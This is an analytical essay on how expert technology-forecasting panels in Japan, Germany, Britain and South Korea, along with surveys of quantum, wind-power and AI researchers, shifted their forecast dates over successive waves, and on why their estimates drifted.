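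| Writing, debugging and testing programs automatically | 2029 | 2032 |
| Drafting and amending legislation automatically | 2028 | 2033 |
| About 30 percent of the working-age generation not working, because AI does most tasks | 2032 | 2036 |
| Social agreement on relations between people and machines | 2035 | 2035 |

The "Data science, AI" topics each received between 194 and 252 answers, while topics in the science of services received between 55 and 69. The forecast dates for AI, however, were close to those for robotics and networks. The average date for technical realization was 2026.7 for the 11 AI topics, 2027.0 for robotics and 2027.8 for networks. For social realization, it was 2028.9 for AI, 2029.1 for robotics and 2029.3 for networks. If respondents were caught up in a boom, it led them to answer more AI questions but not to forecast noticeably earlier dates.

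The forecasts for language were too cautious. The first questionnaire opened on 20 February 2019, six days after OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write several plausible paragraphs. The forecast year for generating natural text, images and sound was eight years away, and for natural conversation nine. ChatGPT came out less than four years after the survey. Kishimoto and Tomizawa, who work at NISTEP, describe it as so natural that it feels like talking to a person, which very nearly matches the survey's description of the topic. People in Japan could use it free of charge at once, so both stages arrived at least five years early.

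Conversation still feels unnatural in places, so the topic is arguably only partly realized. The panels that judged the older surveys would readily have accepted partial realization, however, and the forecast would still have been too late. The median forecast for cloned animals was also too late because it missed a breakthrough. Forecasts for solar cells and metastasis erred in the opposite direction, and their dates slipped later.

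The forecast dates for office work may prove more accurate. By late 2026 AI agents could browse the web, send email and make purchases through the user's connected accounts. That covers part of a secretary's job, one year before the forecast technical date and four years before the social one. Programming is further ahead of schedule. AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, although the survey topic also required a worldwide catalogue of open-source software.

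Unlike the other topics, the one on employment depends on employers, governments and people's wishes as well as on machines. Far fewer than 30 percent of the working-age generation have stopped working because of AI, and the forecast year is still ten years away. Respondents may have underestimated the technology and still be right about how slowly society changes, or they may have expected society to change too quickly.

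### General AI in the twelfth survey

The twelfth survey's committees wrote more ambitious topics, including general-purpose AI that equals or surpasses specialists and measures to deal with the "singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human beings. Respondents gave these two topics importance scores of 79 and 78, close to the average of 79 for all the survey's AI topics. AI that can form hypotheses and test or prove them received 72. A personal AI for each individual, roughly what companies such as OpenAI now sell, received the lowest score, 63.

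Wording strongly affects these scores. The 2019 topic in which 30 percent of the working-age generation would not work scored 62. A topic in the twelfth survey, on using AI to create jobs and halve working hours, scored 86, the joint highest of the AI topics. Both describe machines doing much of the work that people do now. The questionnaire asks how important a topic is for Japan, so a pleasant description of the same change will score higher.

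The experts did not make AI their first priority, even with more AI topics to rate. According to Keguan Japan, the five topics with the highest importance scores in the twelfth survey concern battery recycling, urban flooding, river embankments, intrusion into control systems, and weather forecasting. None of them is explicitly about AI, although AI is prominent in the survey's accompanying scenarios of Japan in 2050.

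A forecast year for general AI would be difficult to check in any case. AIST points out that researchers have no agreed definition of it, so the date when people consider it achieved will vary greatly with the definition. It also warns that, without a standard, companies can use predictions of general AI as marketing. The topic narrows the question a little by comparing AI with specialists, but it doesn't specify which specialists or how many fields. Judging by mathematics alone, a panel that met in December 2026 could mark the topic as partly realized.

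## Did the pandemic change experts' dates or only their priorities?

NISTEP published the results of the eleventh survey in November 2019, a few weeks before doctors identified the first cases of COVID-19. In September 2020, after Japan's second wave of infections, it asked experts about the same 702 topics again, and 1,363 replied. Because the topics were the same and only 15 months had passed since the second round of the original survey, the follow-up is an unusually clean test of how experts react to a large event. The experts changed many of their priorities sharply. They changed their dates too, but seldom by more than two years, and the method of asking could account for some of a shift that small.

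### What moved

The table shows the seven topics that, according to NISTEP's summary of the follow-up, were in the top ten both for rise in importance and for movement to an earlier date. The importance index runs from −2 to +2, and the dates are for social realization.

| Topic | Importance, 2019 | Importance, 2020 | Forecast year, 2019 | Forecast year, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid detection of traces of pathogens in public buildings, airports and railways | 0.61 | 1.37 | 2032 | 2029 |
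| Indoor monitoring and control to limit outbreaks and other health risks | 0.76 | 1.28 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Portable sensor for infection, infectiousness and susceptibility | 1.00 | 1.44 | 2031 | 2029 |
| Predicting how a new infectious disease will affect people | 0.89 | 1.32 | 2032 | 2029 |
| Forecasting epidemics from medical records and web data | 0.85 | 1.25 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Advanced virtual reality for meetings and managing factories | 0.82 | 1.20 | 2027 | 2025 |
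| Monitoring office workers' health and productivity | 0.71 | 1.05 | 2030 | 2027 |

Keguan Japan reported in 2021 that pathogen detection rose from 553rd place in importance to 9th, and the portable sensor from 212th to 6th. The sensor was the only topic already rated highly in 2019 that gained much. Most of the large gains went to topics that experts had rated fairly unimportant a year earlier.

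Respondents also forecast earlier dates for some topics with no medical content. They moved unstaffed shops, factories, warehouses and home deliveries from 2029 to 2027, and a shift to flexible work without commuting from 2030 to 2028. The flexible work topic had the second-highest importance score of all 702 topics, 1.56.

The largest delays were in space, nuclear power and other big engineering projects. Forecasts slipped by two years for a permanent crewed base on the Moon or Mars (2040 to 2042), a supersonic airliner that could compete with ordinary ones (2037 to 2039) and fast-breeder reactors (2047 to 2049). NISTEP concluded that technologies experts had expected early might now come even earlier, and those expected late even later.

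### Had respondents seen the 2019 answers?

Respondents to the 2019 survey saw the group's answers between rounds. NISTEP's summary of the follow-up does not mention whether its respondents saw the 2019 results, but it describes the questionnaire as covering changes in importance and in the outlook for realization. It is hard to report a change without some idea of the starting point, and some of the respondents had answered in 2019.

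The stability of the dates also suggests that respondents started from the old ones. A typical AI topic received about 220 answers in the 2019 survey. The follow-up had about a quarter as many respondents, so a similar topic would have received about 55. If those people had chosen dates without reference to the old ones, and their answers had an interquartile range of ten years, the median would have a standard error of about 1.3 years. Chance alone would then have moved about 40 of the 702 topics at least two years later, and about as many at least two years earlier. But of the ten topics with the largest delays, five moved by two years and three by only one. The other two, fusion power and building in space, had forecast years after 2050 in both surveys.

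If the interquartile range were five years, chance would move only one or two topics that far. But in the tenth survey, answers on social realization agreed that closely only after respondents had seen the group's results. On either assumption, the follow-up's respondents probably had the 2019 dates in front of them or in mind.

If so, a change in the mix of experts matters less than usual because everyone adjusted the same starting date. But the dates are a weaker guide to what these experts would have said unprompted. People who adjust a given figure tend to stay close to it, which would make the pandemic's effect look too small. Asking what the pandemic has changed also invites people to report a change, which would make the effect look too large.

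### Near topics nearer, distant topics further away

The delays are about what normal slippage would produce. Repeated topics in the sixth survey slipped by an average of 1.26 years per year, and at that rate a topic would move about 1.6 years later in 15 months without any pandemic. The Moon base moved two years. Space-based solar power moved one year in the follow-up, from 2048 to 2049. In 1977, space specialists had forecast a similar power station for 2003, so the date has moved 46 years over a period of 43 years.

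It is more surprising that the other topics slipped so little. The ten largest delays were one or two years, so the average topic must have slipped much less than in the 1990s. A respondent who left a 2019 forecast of 2035 unchanged had in effect shortened the expected wait by more than a year, perhaps without meaning to.

The dates may have moved earlier because respondents expected more money and demand. Companies that had to keep staff apart had a new reason to buy robots, and governments had a new reason to pay for disease surveillance. The Japanese government did later spend more on vaccine development. MEXT (2025) recounts how Japan failed to develop its own vaccine early in the pandemic and had to import vaccines from Europe and the United States. The cabinet adopted a vaccine strategy in June 2021, and the ministry began funding research centres in the 2022 financial year.

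Respondents in September 2020 could only have anticipated the extra research funding, and vaccine research would not directly produce a pathogen detector for railway stations. Higher demand should affect social realization more than technical realization, because customers can speed up a product's adoption more easily than its invention. NISTEP found that respondents expected both kinds of realization sooner for topics related to the pandemic. More research funding could explain that, but so could a general feeling that anything to do with infection had become urgent.

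The other main explanation is salience, the tendency to give more weight to whatever is vivid and recent. In June 2020, NISTEP asked about 2,000 experts how the pandemic would affect Japanese science, and 1,412 replied. NISTEP compared their answers with a survey from July 2011, four months after the earthquake and tsunami in eastern Japan, and found that experts were more worried about the effects on science in 2020. Worried experts could easily rate a pathogen detector as more important and then expect it sooner, without any new laboratory results. The overlap between the largest rises in importance and the largest changes in forecast date fits this explanation, but it also fits the more defensible idea that society finishes important things faster.

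The survey method could also produce this pattern. A second round tends to move dates towards about ten years ahead, and the published 2019 dates had been through one, whereas the follow-up appears to have been a single questionnaire. Near topics would therefore look nearer in the follow-up, and distant ones further away, even if nobody had changed their mind. This explanation fails if respondents were adjusting the 2019 dates. It also cannot explain why the ten topics that moved forward most were all about infection, remote work or automation.

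These explanations imply different patterns after 2020. If respondents were anticipating money and demand, they should keep giving earlier dates for as long as the spending lasts. If they were reacting to a vivid event, their dates should move later again once people stop thinking about it, much as expectations fall after the peak in the hype cycle.

### Reading the results with care

NISTEP says that the follow-up shows possible changes and does not replace the 2019 results. The shifts in date are small compared with the five-year bands respondents chose from in 2019. If 35 out of 100 respondents choose the band that contains the median, each year within it corresponds to seven people, so about 14 people switching to an earlier band could move the forecast by two years. Yokoo and Koshiba found shifts that large between the two rounds of the tenth survey, without any outside event.

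The largest changes in importance are much harder to dismiss as chance. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.9, the difference between a score based on 220 answers and one based on 55 has a standard error of about 0.14. The 0.76 rise for pathogen detection is more than five times that. NISTEP found that scores had generally become more dispersed, but having fewer answers would by itself spread them out, so experts had not necessarily become more divided about what matters.

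NISTEP also separated out 279 topics that it considered relevant to society after the pandemic. Respondents rated them as more important than the other topics, and the forecast dates for about a fifth of them moved forward by a year or more. According to Keguan Japan, NISTEP chose the 279 topics using about 30,000 press releases that companies, ministries and prefectures issued between 1 March and 11 July 2020. It extracted characteristic words from the releases about COVID-19 and used the most frequent ones to narrow down the list.

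An advantage of this procedure is that it did not depend on respondents' answers. But it selects topics that use the vocabulary of press releases, and these may have little to do with the pandemic. Three of the ten most delayed topics were among the 279, although those ten were space projects, nuclear power, deep drilling, a city at sea and a supersonic airliner. Because the selection is so loose, the gap between the 279 and the other topics probably understates the effect on technologies actually related to COVID-19.

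The 2019 survey does not provide a control group either, because it does not show how the same experts would have answered in September 2020 without the pandemic. Instead, NISTEP could reasonably have compared experts who worked on infection with those who did not, since the pandemic's prominence should affect both groups, while real research progress should be clearer to the specialists.

### What was left by 2024

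Experts answered the twelfth survey almost four years after the follow-up. According to Keguan Japan, none of the survey's five most important topics is about infection. Only one of the five, technology to prevent intrusion into control systems, had been in the follow-up's top ten, and its score rose from 1.39 to 1.85.

The 2024 top-five list is weak evidence that experts lost interest in infection, because a top-five list from September 2020, in the middle of the pandemic, would also have contained no topic specifically about infection. The highest-placed topic devoted to infection then was the portable sensor, in sixth place. The leading topic was a wearable device that monitors many things in the body, including drug levels, cancer markers and signs of infection. The 2024 list also cannot show whether pathogen detection fell back to 553rd place or stayed in the top twenty.

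Comparing raw scores cannot settle the question because the twelfth survey's scores are generally higher. The top score rose from 1.57 in the follow-up to 1.95. The new index apparently counts low ratings as zero, but that alone could not raise a score of 1.39 above about 1.70, even if everybody had chosen "very high" or "very low". Experts must have become more worried about intrusion, or the form changed in some other way. For example, merging "very high" and "high" into a single answer worth 2 points would raise most scores.

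Kishimoto and Tomizawa's list of AI topics also suggests a general rise in scores. Ten of the AI topics in the eleventh survey have one close counterpart in the twelfth, and eight of the ten scored higher in the twelfth. The average gain was about five points out of 100. An infection topic that kept its 2020 score would therefore have fallen relative to the others.

Changes in wording make comparisons harder still. The intrusion topic kept almost the same wording, but the twelfth survey's list was longer and came from different committees. The closest topic to the wearable device in Kishimoto and Tomizawa's list is an AI topic about predicting a person's health from data that such devices collect. It scored 83 out of 100, compared with 89 for the device in the follow-up. That is still above the 2024 average of 79 for AI topics, so interest in monitoring health seems to have continued after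 the emergency, though the two topics describe different products. A fair test would compare the ranks of infection topics with unchanged wording in 2019, 2020 and 2024.

Most of the dates cannot yet be checked against results. Of the ten topics that moved forward most, only virtual reality for meetings and factories had a forecast year, 2025, that had passed by December 2026. Companies sell systems for both uses, so a panel would probably mark the topic at least partly realized, but ordinary video calls met most of the demand the pandemic created. The forecast year for both unstaffed shops and epidemic forecasting is 2027.

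The portable sensor is forecast for 2029. Home antigen tests, which became common during the pandemic, already do part of its job by showing whether someone is infected. They do not measure whether an uninfected person is susceptible, as the topic requires, so an assessor who accepts partial success could count the forecast as fulfilled early, while a strict one would count it as not yet fulfilled.

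## Do other repeated expert panels show the same patterns?

Japan's surveys asked Japanese experts questions written by Japanese committees, so the slipping dates could be specific to Japan or something that happens with any panel. Few other governments have repeated a survey often enough to tell, but German experts once answered almost the whole Japanese questionnaire. Two specialist series, on quantum computers and wind power, show what happens to forecasts when a field moves faster than its experts expected.

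| Series | Waves | What respondents estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1993 and 1998, with a smaller joint survey with Japan in between | Year each topic would arrive |
| South Korea | Six, from 1994 to 2022 | Year each topic would arrive |
| Britain | One, in 1994–95 | Period in which each topic would arrive |
| Quantum computers | Yearly since 2019 | Chance of a code-breaking machine within 5 to 30 years |
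| Wind power | 2015 and 2020 | Future cost of electricity |

### Two countries, one questionnaire

After reunification, with budgets tight, the German research ministry wanted a longer-term view of technology and decided to use Japan's survey. The Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research, which studies technology policy, translated Japan's fifth survey. *Outlook for Japanese and German Future Technology* (Kuwahara, Yuasa and colleagues, 1994) compared the two countries' answers on 1,146 topics. The German team kept the questions as close to the Japanese as it could, so that any disagreement would reflect the experts and not the wording. It also finished its second round before NISTEP's results came out in English, so the German respondents did not know the dates the Japanese experts had forecast. Both rounds were completed by 857 Germans and 2,385 Japanese.

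The average forecast year was 2006 in both countries. However, the form covered 1991 to 2020, so two panels with no strong views could have agreed on 2006 by choosing the middle of that range, the end of 2005.

The individual topics are better evidence. The German and Japanese forecast years were less than one year apart for 24 percent of topics, less than two years apart for 44 percent and less than three for 62 percent, so the typical gap was a little over two years. If the two panels' dates had been unrelated but had the same spread, only about 30 percent of topics would have been less than three years apart. Assuming roughly bell-shaped distributions, the figures imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the two panels' dates. Anchoring on the middle of a form cannot produce that correlation, because it would not lead both panels to put the same topics early and the same topics late.

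The gaps are still wider than chance alone would produce. If half of each field's panel answered a given topic, about 27 Germans and 80 Japanese, and answers had an interquartile range of ten years, the difference between the two medians would have a standard error of about 2.1 years. The medians would then be within three years of each other for 85 percent of topics, but they were that close for only 62 percent. So the national panels did disagree about many individual technologies, although the disagreements cancelled out over the whole list.

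Replacing every Japanese respondent with a German one changed the panel far more than anything that happened between two Japanese waves, yet it did not change the average forecast date. When Japan repeated 380 topics five years later, their forecast dates slipped by 6.3 years on average, nearly all in the same direction. A change in respondents is therefore a poor explanation for such a large shift in an average over hundreds of topics. It remains a serious possibility for a single topic, where panels ordinarily differ by two or three years.

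The Germans also answered about a year after the Japanese. At the rate Japanese dates were slipping, a comparable panel should have forecast dates about a year later, but the German average was not noticeably later. Either the German respondents were slightly more optimistic or forecast dates do not slip steadily from year to year.

### Where the two panels parted

German and Japanese experts differed consistently in some fields. The Japanese expected earlier dates for transport and for information and electronics, while the Germans expected earlier dates for communications and space. The gap in communications was 1.8 years, which is large when the expected wait was 12 to 14 years. Kuwahara and colleagues suggest that Japan's remote areas make a nationwide network harder to build than in central Europe. The Germans may have been earlier on space because Germany shared the work with European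 partners while Japan ran its own programme. These explanations are plausible, but the comparison does not test them, and the German space result rests on only 29 people.

Importance ratings diverged much more than forecast dates. The average index was 65 in Japan and 59 in Germany, but the gap was much wider on a few topics. Building seaweed "pastures" on sandy coasts scored 66 in Japan and 15 in Germany, and methods for steering shoals of fish scored 60 and 9. Grupp and Reiß (1997), in *Foresight in German Science and Technology*, describe the same pattern, with close agreement on when developments would happen and significant disagreement on their importance and the obstacles to them. They connect the disagreement to differences between the two research systems, which is what one would expect. For example, a country with a small fishing fleet has little use for automated trawlers.

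The same split appeared inside Japan, where space and energy specialists gave similar dates for an orbiting power station but very different importance scores. Importance depends on who is asking and for whom, while experts base their dates more on research news that circulates internationally, so the members of an international panel can share the same mistakes.

Translation added some noise to the comparison. One Japanese topic asked about capsules that make people younger while they sleep, and the translators, who could not tell whether it meant a pill or a chamber, chose a chamber. Another asked for the "totally" loss-free use of energy, and some German respondents took it for a perpetual-motion machine and refused to answer or ticked "never". The comparison treated every answer of "not by 2020" as 2021–2025, so some objections to the wording were counted as late forecasts. Three topics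 had to be excluded, including one on organ transplants becoming as regular in Japan as in Europe, which made no sense as a question to Europeans.

Both forms also asked respondents how precisely they could date each topic. The top grade meant a range of about three years or less on the Japanese form and less than five years on the German one. The bottom grade meant more than five years on both. This is one of the few places where the Japanese series recorded respondents' own uncertainty, which cannot be inferred from the spread of their answers.

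### Germany's second survey, and why there was no third

The two countries next ran a joint survey called the Mini-Delphi. According to NISTEP, committees in both countries chose the topics together and contributed almost equal numbers, which removed the main complaint about the first comparison. But Cuhls reports in *Development and Perspectives of Foresight in Germany* that the organisers reworded some topics between the first and second rounds to make them more precise. The change probably improved the questions, but it made the effect of the second round harder to judge, because respondents were no longer reconsidering the same statement.

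The 1998 survey, Delphi '98, was developed in Germany. More than 100 specialists wrote its 1,070 topics in 12 fields, and Cuhls and Blind (2001), in *Foresight in Germany*, describe it as concentrating more on German needs. Over 7,000 people received the questionnaire, about a third of them (more than 2,400) replied, and almost 1,900 finished. The response rate for Japan's fifth survey was 83 percent, so the German panel was much more self-selected.

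Cuhls, Blind and Grupp (1998) explain in *Delphi98 Ergebnisse* that the organisers matched some topics with Japan's sixth survey and others with the German survey of 1993, to allow comparison across countries and over time. More than 100 topics from 1993 went into the second questionnaire unchanged. Like Japan's 380 repeated topics, they are biased towards unfinished technologies, but more strongly, because the committees kept only what still seemed topical out of more than 1,100 statements.

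The most original part of Delphi '98 was a set of 19 "megatrends", statements about society rather than technology. The organisers used the answers to sort respondents into types, such as optimists about Germany as a place to invest, pessimists about the environment, and sceptics about progress. They could then check whether a person's general mood affected their technology forecasts. Japan's surveys have no equally direct way to separate mood from evidence.

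One megatrend can now be checked. Of those who answered, 74 percent agreed that technical progress and the movement of jobs around the world would permanently raise average unemployment in most developed countries, and they mostly placed this between 1999 and 2006. German unemployment rose until 2005, then fell for more than a decade to less than half its peak. The respondents were answering as informed citizens, not as labour economists, so it would be unfair to blame their expertise. But German unemployment was very high when they answered, and the majority seems to have projected it forward as a permanent trend. This looks a lot like salience, the same tendency that may have lifted the infection topics in Japan in 2020.

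Germany did not hold a third survey of this kind. According to Cuhls, the project ended when a general election brought in a new government that did not see its predecessor's study as a priority. The ministry moved to a process of workshops and discussion called Futur. The German series therefore has only two large waves, which can show a change between them but not whether that change was part of a trend.

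Japan's surveys also had unusual continuity in personnel. Kuwahara and colleagues note that the same person, a former director of Mitsubishi's research institute, chaired the steering committee for the first five surveys. That must have helped keep the questions stable, but it also means that one person's idea of a good topic influenced twenty years of data.

### Britain and South Korea

Britain launched its Technology Foresight Programme in 1994. POST, the British parliament's science and technology office, describes it as a flagship policy meant to tie public spending on science more closely to wealth creation. Fifteen panels covered different sectors, and the programme included a Delphi survey. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, welcomed the openness of the survey and of the method for finding experts, in which specialists nominated other specialists. It objected that the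 timetable had pushed panels to form conclusions before anyone had fully analysed the data, and it found the choice of panels arbitrary.

If the panels wrote their conclusions before they had absorbed the Delphi survey, it cannot have influenced them much. Officials would then have been less likely to make the British forecasts come true, or prevent them from coming true, by acting on them, so the forecasts would be a better test in that respect.

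*The UK technology foresight programme* (Brandes, 2009) assessed the experts' estimates fourteen years after the programme's report. This kind of assessment can show whether the dates were right, but it cannot show drift, which takes at least two surveys that ask the same questions. Japan's surveys can show drift because they give many dates for the same goals, but Japan has no good record of when anything arrived.

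South Korea's survey program is the closest to Japan's. It began national surveys in 1994 and had completed six by 2022, while cutting the list from more than 1,100 topics to about 240. Once the forecast years for the first survey's topics had passed, KISTEP, the country's official planning institute, judged roughly 40 percent of them fully realized and 30 percent partly realized.

The combined figure of about 70 percent is the same as Japan's, but this seems more likely to come from the method than from equal forecasting skill. When a committee chooses plausible developments and a panel can rate them "partly" realized, the total will probably end up near 70 percent whoever supplies the dates. Japanese panels rated only 10 to 28 percent of topics as fully realized after about twenty years, well below the Korean share. Korea's share may be higher because the country was catching up in the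 1990s, and it is easier to date something that a richer country is already building. The Korean assessors may also have been more generous, but nobody has had both groups judge the same list.

### When the experts were too cautious

The national surveys mostly had trouble with technologies that arrived late. Two specialist series moved the other way.

Every year since 2019, the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, and the security company evolutionQ have asked quantum computing specialists the same question about how likely it is that a quantum computer will be able to break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, within 24 hours. Respondents choose a probability range for each of several periods, from the next 5 years to the next 30. The organisers publish two averages, one using the low end of each range and one using the high end. For the next ten years, these averages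 rose from about 19 and 34 percent in 2024 to about 28 and 49 percent in 2025.

A question about "the next ten years" moves forward with the calendar, so the same answer in every edition would mean that the machine stayed equally far away, a slippage rate of 1. The answers rose instead. If the yearly chance is constant, the earlier figures of 19 and 34 percent correspond to median waits of about 33 and 17 years, and the later figures of 28 and 49 percent to about 21 and 10 years. The median wait therefore shortened by more than a third in twelve months.

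There was evidence to justify a revision. In 2025 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, estimated that fewer than a million imperfect qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break RSA-2048 in under a week. In 2019 he and a colleague had estimated 20 million, for a faster attack. But the panel was small and had shrunk from 32 people to 26. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points and the two panels were separate, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 8 points. The averages rose by 9 and 15 points. Many of the same specialists answer each year, which makes the comparison more reliable than this calculation implies, though the published averages don't separate them from the newcomers.

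The wind surveys are the best example of costs falling faster than experts expected. Ryan Wiser of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and colleagues surveyed 163 wind specialists in 2015. In the middle scenario, respondents expected the cost of electricity from wind to fall by 24 to 30 percent by 2030 and by 35 to 41 percent by 2050, depending on the type of turbine site. Within five years, costs had fallen much further than they predicted. In 2020, Wiser's team surveyed 140 specialists, who expected a fall of 37 to 49 percent by 2050. Because costs were already much lower, their forecast for 2050 was about half the 2015 panel's.

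The forecast percentage hardly changed between the two surveys. Specialists in 2015 expected costs to fall by a little under 40% over the following decades. In 2020, when costs had just collapsed, specialists expected a further fall of about the same size or slightly larger from the new, lower level. Japan's panels similarly placed success with metastasis about 16 years ahead in survey after survey. In both cases, experts seem to have projected a fixed number of years or a fixed percentage from the current state of the field. This produces dates that keep slipping when a technology advances slowly, and forecasts that are repeatedly too cautious when it advances quickly.

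The parallel is limited, because two waves are very few and a constant rate of improvement is a sensible assumption for a mature industry. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016) also warn that the choice of experts and the design of the survey can bias energy forecasts, that different studies are hard to compare, and that experts remain overconfident, giving ranges that are too narrow. With a wider range, the wind specialists in 2015 could have covered the outcome even if their middle estimate was wrong.

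### Do short horizons and measurable targets help?

Fye and colleagues (2013) scored a collection of published technology forecasts and tested which of nine features went with accuracy. Only time horizon and method had a statistically significant effect. Near-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones, as NISTEP also found in its 2004 check of Japan's early surveys. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones.

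They found that forecasts relying on experts had the most events that eventually happened, but quantitative methods predicted the dates better. This closely fits Japan's record of a high realization rate and unreliable dates. It also gives surveys some reason to keep asking experts to pick topics, but to be more cautious about publishing a single forecast year.

Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts overestimated how long technologies would take to arrive about as often as they underestimated it. The apparent conflict with the drift in Japan's surveys may arise because a timing test relies on technologies that did arrive, while most of the repeated topics in those surveys are technologies that did not.

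In a 2018 paper, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory assessed forecasts made in the 1990s about military technology by 2020. They rated overall accuracy as quite high, even at a range of 20 to 30 years. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles. In Japan's surveys, forecasts about communications were likewise more accurate than those about transport. This may be because information technology improved along fairly steady trends for decades, whereas a new engine or a tunnel depends on one difficult project.

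Measurable targets probably do more to help people learn from a forecast than to make it right the first time. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts from government documents needed more interpretation than others but succeeded about as often. The wind forecasts had a precise target, dollars per unit of electricity, and missed badly within five years. Because the target was precise, the miss was obvious and Wiser's team could correct the forecast. A Japanese topic such as "effective measures against cancer metastasis" could be wrong for decades without anyone being able to say by how much.

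### What recurs and what is Japanese

Several patterns appear in every repeated panel that has been studied. Near-term forecasts do better than distant ones, and forecasts about information technology do better than those about heavy engineering. Experts from different places agree far more on dates than on importance. The 70 percent figure also recurs, at least in Korea.

The steady slippage of one year per year is less general than it appears from the Japanese data alone. Experts lowered their wind cost forecasts and moved their quantum estimates earlier when the evidence changed. The same may well be true of many technologies that Japan's committees stopped asking about because they had arrived. Experts do seem to repeat roughly the same interval from each new starting point, but only two or three series are long enough to show this, so it is more a hypothesis than a finding.

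Japan is unusual mainly because it kept repeating its surveys. No other country in this comparison asked about the same goals as often over as many decades, and most of the others changed their method or stopped when a government changed. Japan's record is therefore the best one for studying drift, but there is no second record of the same length to check it against. Although surveys of AI researchers have a much shorter history, they have kept some of their main questions nearly identical from wave to wave, which allows one test that Japan's wording changes often prevented.

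## Why did AI researchers' timelines move so much between surveys?

In the summer of 2022, a large group of machine learning researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every human task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. Fifteen months later, a similar group put the date at 2047. The forecast had moved 13 years earlier, whereas forecasts for Japan's 380 repeated topics had moved 6.3 years later over five years. As in Japan, the cause could be new evidence, passing enthusiasm or a change in who answered. The AI surveys are easier to interpret because the organisers kept the questions almost unchanged.

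### Three surveys with the same questions

The series began in 2016, when Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to everyone who had published the year before at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). They asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, which they defined as machines being able to do every task without human help, better and more cheaply than people. A smaller group answered a question about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

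The research project AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the 2023 questions are identical to those in the earlier surveys. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results of both repeat surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in October 2025. The last two columns of the table show the year by which respondents gave each event a 50% chance of happening.

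| Fieldwork | Invited | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | All 1,634 authors contacted from NIPS and ICML 2015 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| June–August 2022 | A random half of the authors from NeurIPS and ICML 2021 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | Authors from six venues in 2022, at 18,459 working addresses | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

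Each person answered a random selection of the questions, so the forecast dates rest on fewer answers than the total number of respondents suggests. In 2023, 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI and 774 for full automation, compared with only 259 and 97 in 2016.

There was also a 2024 wave. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for newer surveys, and Katja Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". The paper published three months later covers only 2022 and 2023.

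### How three points become one date

Each respondent gives three points, each pairing a year with a probability. Someone might give HLMI a 10 percent chance within 10 years, 50 percent within 30 and 90 percent within 80. The organisers then fit a gamma distribution to these points. Gamma distributions are a family of curves for waiting times that climb from zero towards 100 percent. Two numbers, a shape and a scale, determine each curve, and the organisers choose the values that bring the curve closest to the respondent's points.

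They then average the curves. If F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that HLMI arrives within t years, the aggregate is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] ÷ n

and the published date is the year in which F reaches 50 percent.

Suppose three respondents each believe in a constant yearly chance, which is the simplest gamma distribution, and their median waits are 10, 25 and 100 years. They then put the chance of the event happening within 25 years at 82, 50 and 16 percent. The average is 49 percent, so the aggregate date, when the average reaches 50 percent, is about 26 years away. If the third person's median rises from 100 years to 1,000, the aggregate date moves only to about 32 years away, while the plain average of the three medians rises from 45 years to 345. Extreme answers therefore have fairly little effect on the aggregate, and for 2023 the organisers could enter "never"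 as 100 million years without changing the result much.

Other reasonable ways of combining the answers give different dates. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed a similar population in 2019. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), they took the median shape and median scale across respondents instead of averaging the curves. With this method, the 2016 answers give 2058 for HLMI, three years earlier than the original figure, and 2059 for a machine that can write a bestselling novel, ten years later than the original. Zhang and colleagues also note that a gamma curve always reaches 100 percent eventually, so it cannot represent someone who thinks HLMI may never happen.

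Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the surveys and stresses that fitting and averaging the answers both require judgement calls. In a version that pools the HLMI and full-automation answers, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. The middle half of the experts gave anywhere from 1 to 60 percent for 2048.

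None of these choices explains the jump, because the organisers used the same method for all three waves. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they first reported the 2022 date as 2059, and that small changes to the code and data cleaning moved it to 2060.

### The same question in two forms

The organisers put every timing question in two forms and assign them at random. Half the respondents estimate how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. Answers to both forms are points on the same curve, so they should give the same date on average. In 2023, however, the first group put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. The published figure of 24 years combines the two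 groups with equal weight.

Researchers gave shorter timelines when asked for the year an event would reach a fixed probability than when asked for its probability by a fixed year. This happened in all three waves and in Zhang and colleagues' survey. Zhang and colleagues report that the fixed-probability form shortened the expected wait by 57 percent, but their figure is a coefficient on a logarithmic scale (−0.57), which means a reduction of about 43 percent. Nobody knows which form is more accurate. Unsure people may give modest probabilities for whatever years they see, which implies a long wait, whereas people asked when the chance will be even may pick a round number of years, such as 10 or 20.

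The form of the question therefore changes the answer by more than the 13 years that the forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The question's form did not cause that move, because both surveys split respondents evenly between the forms. Among respondents given fixed probabilities, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell by about 12.5 years, with a confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years.

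### Every task, or every job?

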